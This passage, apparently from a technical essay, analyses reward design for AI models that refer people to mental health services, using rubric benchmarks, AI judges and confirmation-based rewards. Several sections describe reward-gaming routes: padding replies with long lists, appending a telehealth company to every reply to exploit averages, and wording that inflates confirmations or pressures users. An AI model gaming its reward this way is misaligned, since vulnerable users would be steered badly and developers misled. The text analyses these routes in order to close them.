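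Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* summarises the technical report. The test has 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 53.5% are not acute, 18.2% are highly serious and 28.3% are emergencies. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria and a third reviewed them. The specialists gave each helpful or harmful behaviour between −10 and 10 points according to its clinical importance. OpenAI then generated four replies per model and had GPT-5.6 Sol check the replies against the criteria.

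The criteria cover eight areas, including practical guidance, seeking context and judging urgency, which all matter for referrals. Cost and informal support aren't separate areas, although a specialist could include either in the criteria for a particular conversation. According to Diario TI, models have improved but still have trouble asking for the right context and matching the urgency of the situation. An assistant that doesn't ask what someone can afford will also have trouble choosing between a clinic and a telehealth company.

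Diario TI also cautions that OpenAI designed the test, chose the grader and published the results. A developer with paying partners would have a greater conflict of interest, so outside clinicians and community workers should write the criteria for its referrals.

How specific the criteria are matters a lot. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the mental health criteria include providing crisis resources, and the health criteria include sending people to emergency care when they need it. Criteria this general can't distinguish a free clinic from a telehealth company.

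*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) has 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and 6,901 criteria, some of which name the crisis service or safety step that a particular case calls for. The researchers tested 25 models. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one of the specified resources. Only 18% of the replies with such a gap offered no route to human help, so a criterion that just asked for "a referral" would have passed most of them.

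Writing thousands of criteria takes a lot of expert time. Rein and colleagues had a language model draft most of them from clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafts and added 1,731 of their own. A developer who let a model write the whole guide would probably get something quite different from what clinicians want.

AI judges would do most of the grading, as in the before-and-after test. Rein and colleagues used three judges and took the majority verdict. The verdict's average agreement with individual clinicians was 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.64 between the clinicians themselves. A majority of three evens out mistakes that a single person would make, so Rein and colleagues don't conclude that the judges are more expert.

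Judges can agree on which replies are better and still differ in strictness. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) graded 20 models in *HealthBench-Psych*, using 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI test. The best model, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.627 out of 1. The three judges ranked the models almost identically, but on average one scored replies 0.077 above the overall mean and another scored them 0.045 below it.

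A judge's strictness doesn't matter if the same judge scores every destination, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the referral shares unchanged. If the lenient judge scored telehealth referrals and the strict one scored clinic referrals, the gap of 0.122 between them would multiply the odds in favour of telehealth by 3.4 at β = 0.1.

The developer should also report fit separately for different problems. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench. Postpartum depression accounted for 26.8% of them and psychosis for 0.9%, or about three conversations. An assistant could send everyone with psychosis to the wrong place, and its average score on a set like that would hardly change.

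### Long lists that nobody uses

The best objection to judging advice is that an assistant can earn credit for suggestions nobody follows, most easily by giving a long list. HealthBench's scoring rule, which Flathers and colleagues reused, divides the points a reply earns by the total positive points available. A list of twelve services is likely to include whatever the criteria call for. Rein and colleagues found that the length of replies affected their ranking of models.

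Suppose a panel writes four criteria for replies to the woman without insurance, and judges compare a reply that recommends only the free clinic with one that lists twelve places.

| Criterion | Points | Clinic only | List of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends care she can afford to continue | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the clinic's wait and suggests help in the meantime | 6 | No | Yes |
| Asks whether she and her sister still get on | 4 | No | No |
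| Names more than three places without saying which to try first | −8 | No | Yes |

There are 20 positive points available, so the short reply scores 10/20, or 0.50. The list scores 8/20, or 0.40, but would score 16/20, or 0.80, without the last criterion.

A penalty like this deals with lists, but the judges still can't tell whether anyone acts on a short, well-chosen suggestion.

### Using confirmations to compare wordings

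Confirmations can fill part of that gap if the developer compares each referral only with other referrals to the same destination. Let c be 1 if a confirmation arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and let b(d) be the average of c over all current referrals to destination d. The full reward is

fit(d) + λ × (c − b(d))

where λ sets how much the confirmation counts.

Suppose an assistant can refer someone to the free clinic in two ways. One gives the address and leads to a confirmation 3% of the time. The other also explains what to bring and what happens at a first visit, and leads to a confirmation 5% of the time. If the assistant uses them equally often, b is 4%. With λ at 1, a confirmed referral gets a bonus of 0.96 and an unconfirmed one gets a penalty of 0.04. The address alone averages 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01 and the fuller explanation averages 0.05 − 0.04 = +0.01, so training favours the fuller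 explanation.

If the clinic reports one in ten visits regardless of the assistant's wording, the explanation gets 50 of every 100 users to the clinic and the address gets 30. The developer can learn which wording works better without knowing the reporting rate.

The bonus doesn't favour any destination, and this follows from algebra rather than from an experiment. Let p(w|d) be the share of referrals to d that use wording w, and let c(w, d) be how often that wording leads to a confirmation. The average bonus for choosing d is

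B(d) = Σ p(w|d) × (c(w, d) − b(d)) = b(d) − b(d) = 0

The sum covers all wordings. It comes to zero because b(d) is itself the average of c(w, d) over those wordings.

Before choosing, a model gives each option a raw score, which it then converts into a probability. In policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, the expected push on the raw score for d is

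π(d) × (B(d) − B̄)

where B̄ is the average of B over all destinations, weighted by their current shares. Every B is zero, so every push is zero. Under the ordinary confirmed-contact reward, s × q takes the place of B. With equal starting shares, the partner's push is then 0.25 × (0.285 − 0.083) = +0.05 and the family's is 0.25 × (0 − 0.083) = −0.02.

The average that GRPO subtracts doesn't have this effect. It is taken across all destinations, so it lowers the partner's reward and the clinic's by the same amount.

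The comparison also removes the incentive to refer people who don't need a referral. A reply with no referral never produces a confirmation, so its average and bonus are both zero. The average bonus for any referral is also zero, so only the fit score affects whether the assistant makes one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The push is zero only while the averages match the assistant's current behaviour. Suppose better wording raises contact rates by a quarter, from 40% to 50% at the clinic and from 30% to 37.5% at the partner. If the developer kept the old averages, clinic referrals would earn an average bonus of 0.01 and partner referrals 0.07. At β = 0.1 and λ = 1, that difference would multiply the odds of choosing the partner over the clinic by about 1.8. The developer therefore has to recalculate the averages throughout training.

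Each average also has to be taken over similar users. If 5% of clinic referrals lead to a confirmation among people with cars and 2% among people without, a shared average of 3.5% rewards sending car owners to the clinic and penalises sending people without cars there. Separate averages for the two groups fix this, but they need more data, because a real user sees only one reply and the rest of the average has to come from other similar users.

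Replies that name several places create another loophole. Suppose the developer compares each reply with the average for its main suggestion. The assistant can then recommend the clinic, add the telehealth company at the end, and have any telehealth confirmations judged against the clinic's low average. It would soon mention the telehealth company in every reply. The developer should therefore compare each reply only with the average for replies that name the same set of destinations.

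The assistant learns slowly where few contacts produce a confirmation. By the sample-size formula used for the before-and-after test, distinguishing a rate of 3% from one of 5% takes about 1,500 conversations per wording. If two wordings for the partner led to contact rates of 20% and 40%, about 85 conversations per wording would be enough. For the sister, c and b are always zero, so the bonus never favours or penalises suggesting her, and the assistant can't learn from it how to encourage the call.

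A language model also uses the same weights to choose a destination and to phrase the advice, so an update meant to improve the phrasing can change the choice. The algebra above doesn't rule this out, and the developer still has to test the trained assistant for a shift in where it sends people.

The strongest objection is that a reply's wording can raise confirmations without helping anyone. Adding "Tell the receptionist that the assistant sent you" might raise confirmations from 3% to 5% by improving reporting alone, with no extra visits. High-pressure wording might produce real visits from people who would have been better off waiting. A follow-up sample can detect the first problem, and the fit assessors can mark down replies that pressure people.

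### Caps, reference mixes and leaving outcomes out

A developer who already uses a confirmed-contact reward may want a quicker change. The simplest restriction is a cap on the partner's share of referrals. With a 25% cap in the four-destination example, the reward divides the remaining 75% among the others, giving 31% to the clinic, 23% to the peer group and 21% to family. Average benefit rises from 0.166 without the cap to 0.222, slightly above the starting level.

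A cap also limits referrals of people who should go to the partner. For the insured users who needed a prescription that week, the same cap would cut average benefit from 0.418 to 0.289. A single cap across all users could be worse, because the assistant could stay under it by sending insured people to the free clinic and uninsured people to the partner. If the developer caps one telehealth company, the reward will favour the next company with a booking link.

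A reference mix sets a target share for every destination. A panel might decide that users like the uninsured woman should be sent to the clinic 50% of the time, to the peer group and family 20% each, and to the partner 10%. With the invented benefits from earlier, that mix has an average benefit of 0.244. The developer can use the existing KL penalty to keep the assistant near the target by replacing the starting shares, π0, with the panel's.

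But an assistant can match the target mix and still send the wrong people to each place. Referring a woman to a sister who takes her money counts towards the family share just as much as referring her to a sister who would drive her to the clinic. The target also goes out of date when a clinic closes or a waiting list doubles, and a county with no free clinic needs a different mix from the start.

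The last option is to use no outcome reward. The developer either trains the assistant only on assessors' judgments of its advice or leaves its referral habits as they are. Training then doesn't depend on who reports back, and the developer doesn't need to collect anyone's appointment records for it. But the assistant has no incentive to help people follow its advice unless the assessors happen to look for that, and any poor habits from earlier training may remain.

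The developer can combine these options. For example, a cap could limit the damage while a panel writes a scoring guide, and the developer could add the comparison between wordings once enough destinations report.

| Option | Situation it suits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fit-based reward alone | Most suitable destinations never report, as with relatives and peer groups | Blinded assessors, current details of local services and a penalty for long lists |
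| Fit-based reward plus comparison of wordings | Several destinations report some contacts, and many users don't act on good advice | Thousands of referrals to each destination and averages that keep up with training |
| Cap on the partner's share | A confirmed-contact reward is already in use and the developer needs a quick limit | Separate caps for different types of user, covering every service with a reporting link |
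| Reference mix | Experts agree on where groups of users should go, but nobody can assess each conversation | Local targets and regular revision |
| No reward for referrals | The assistant already refers people well, or makes too few referrals to measure | Repeated tests, in case training for other purposes changes where it sends people |
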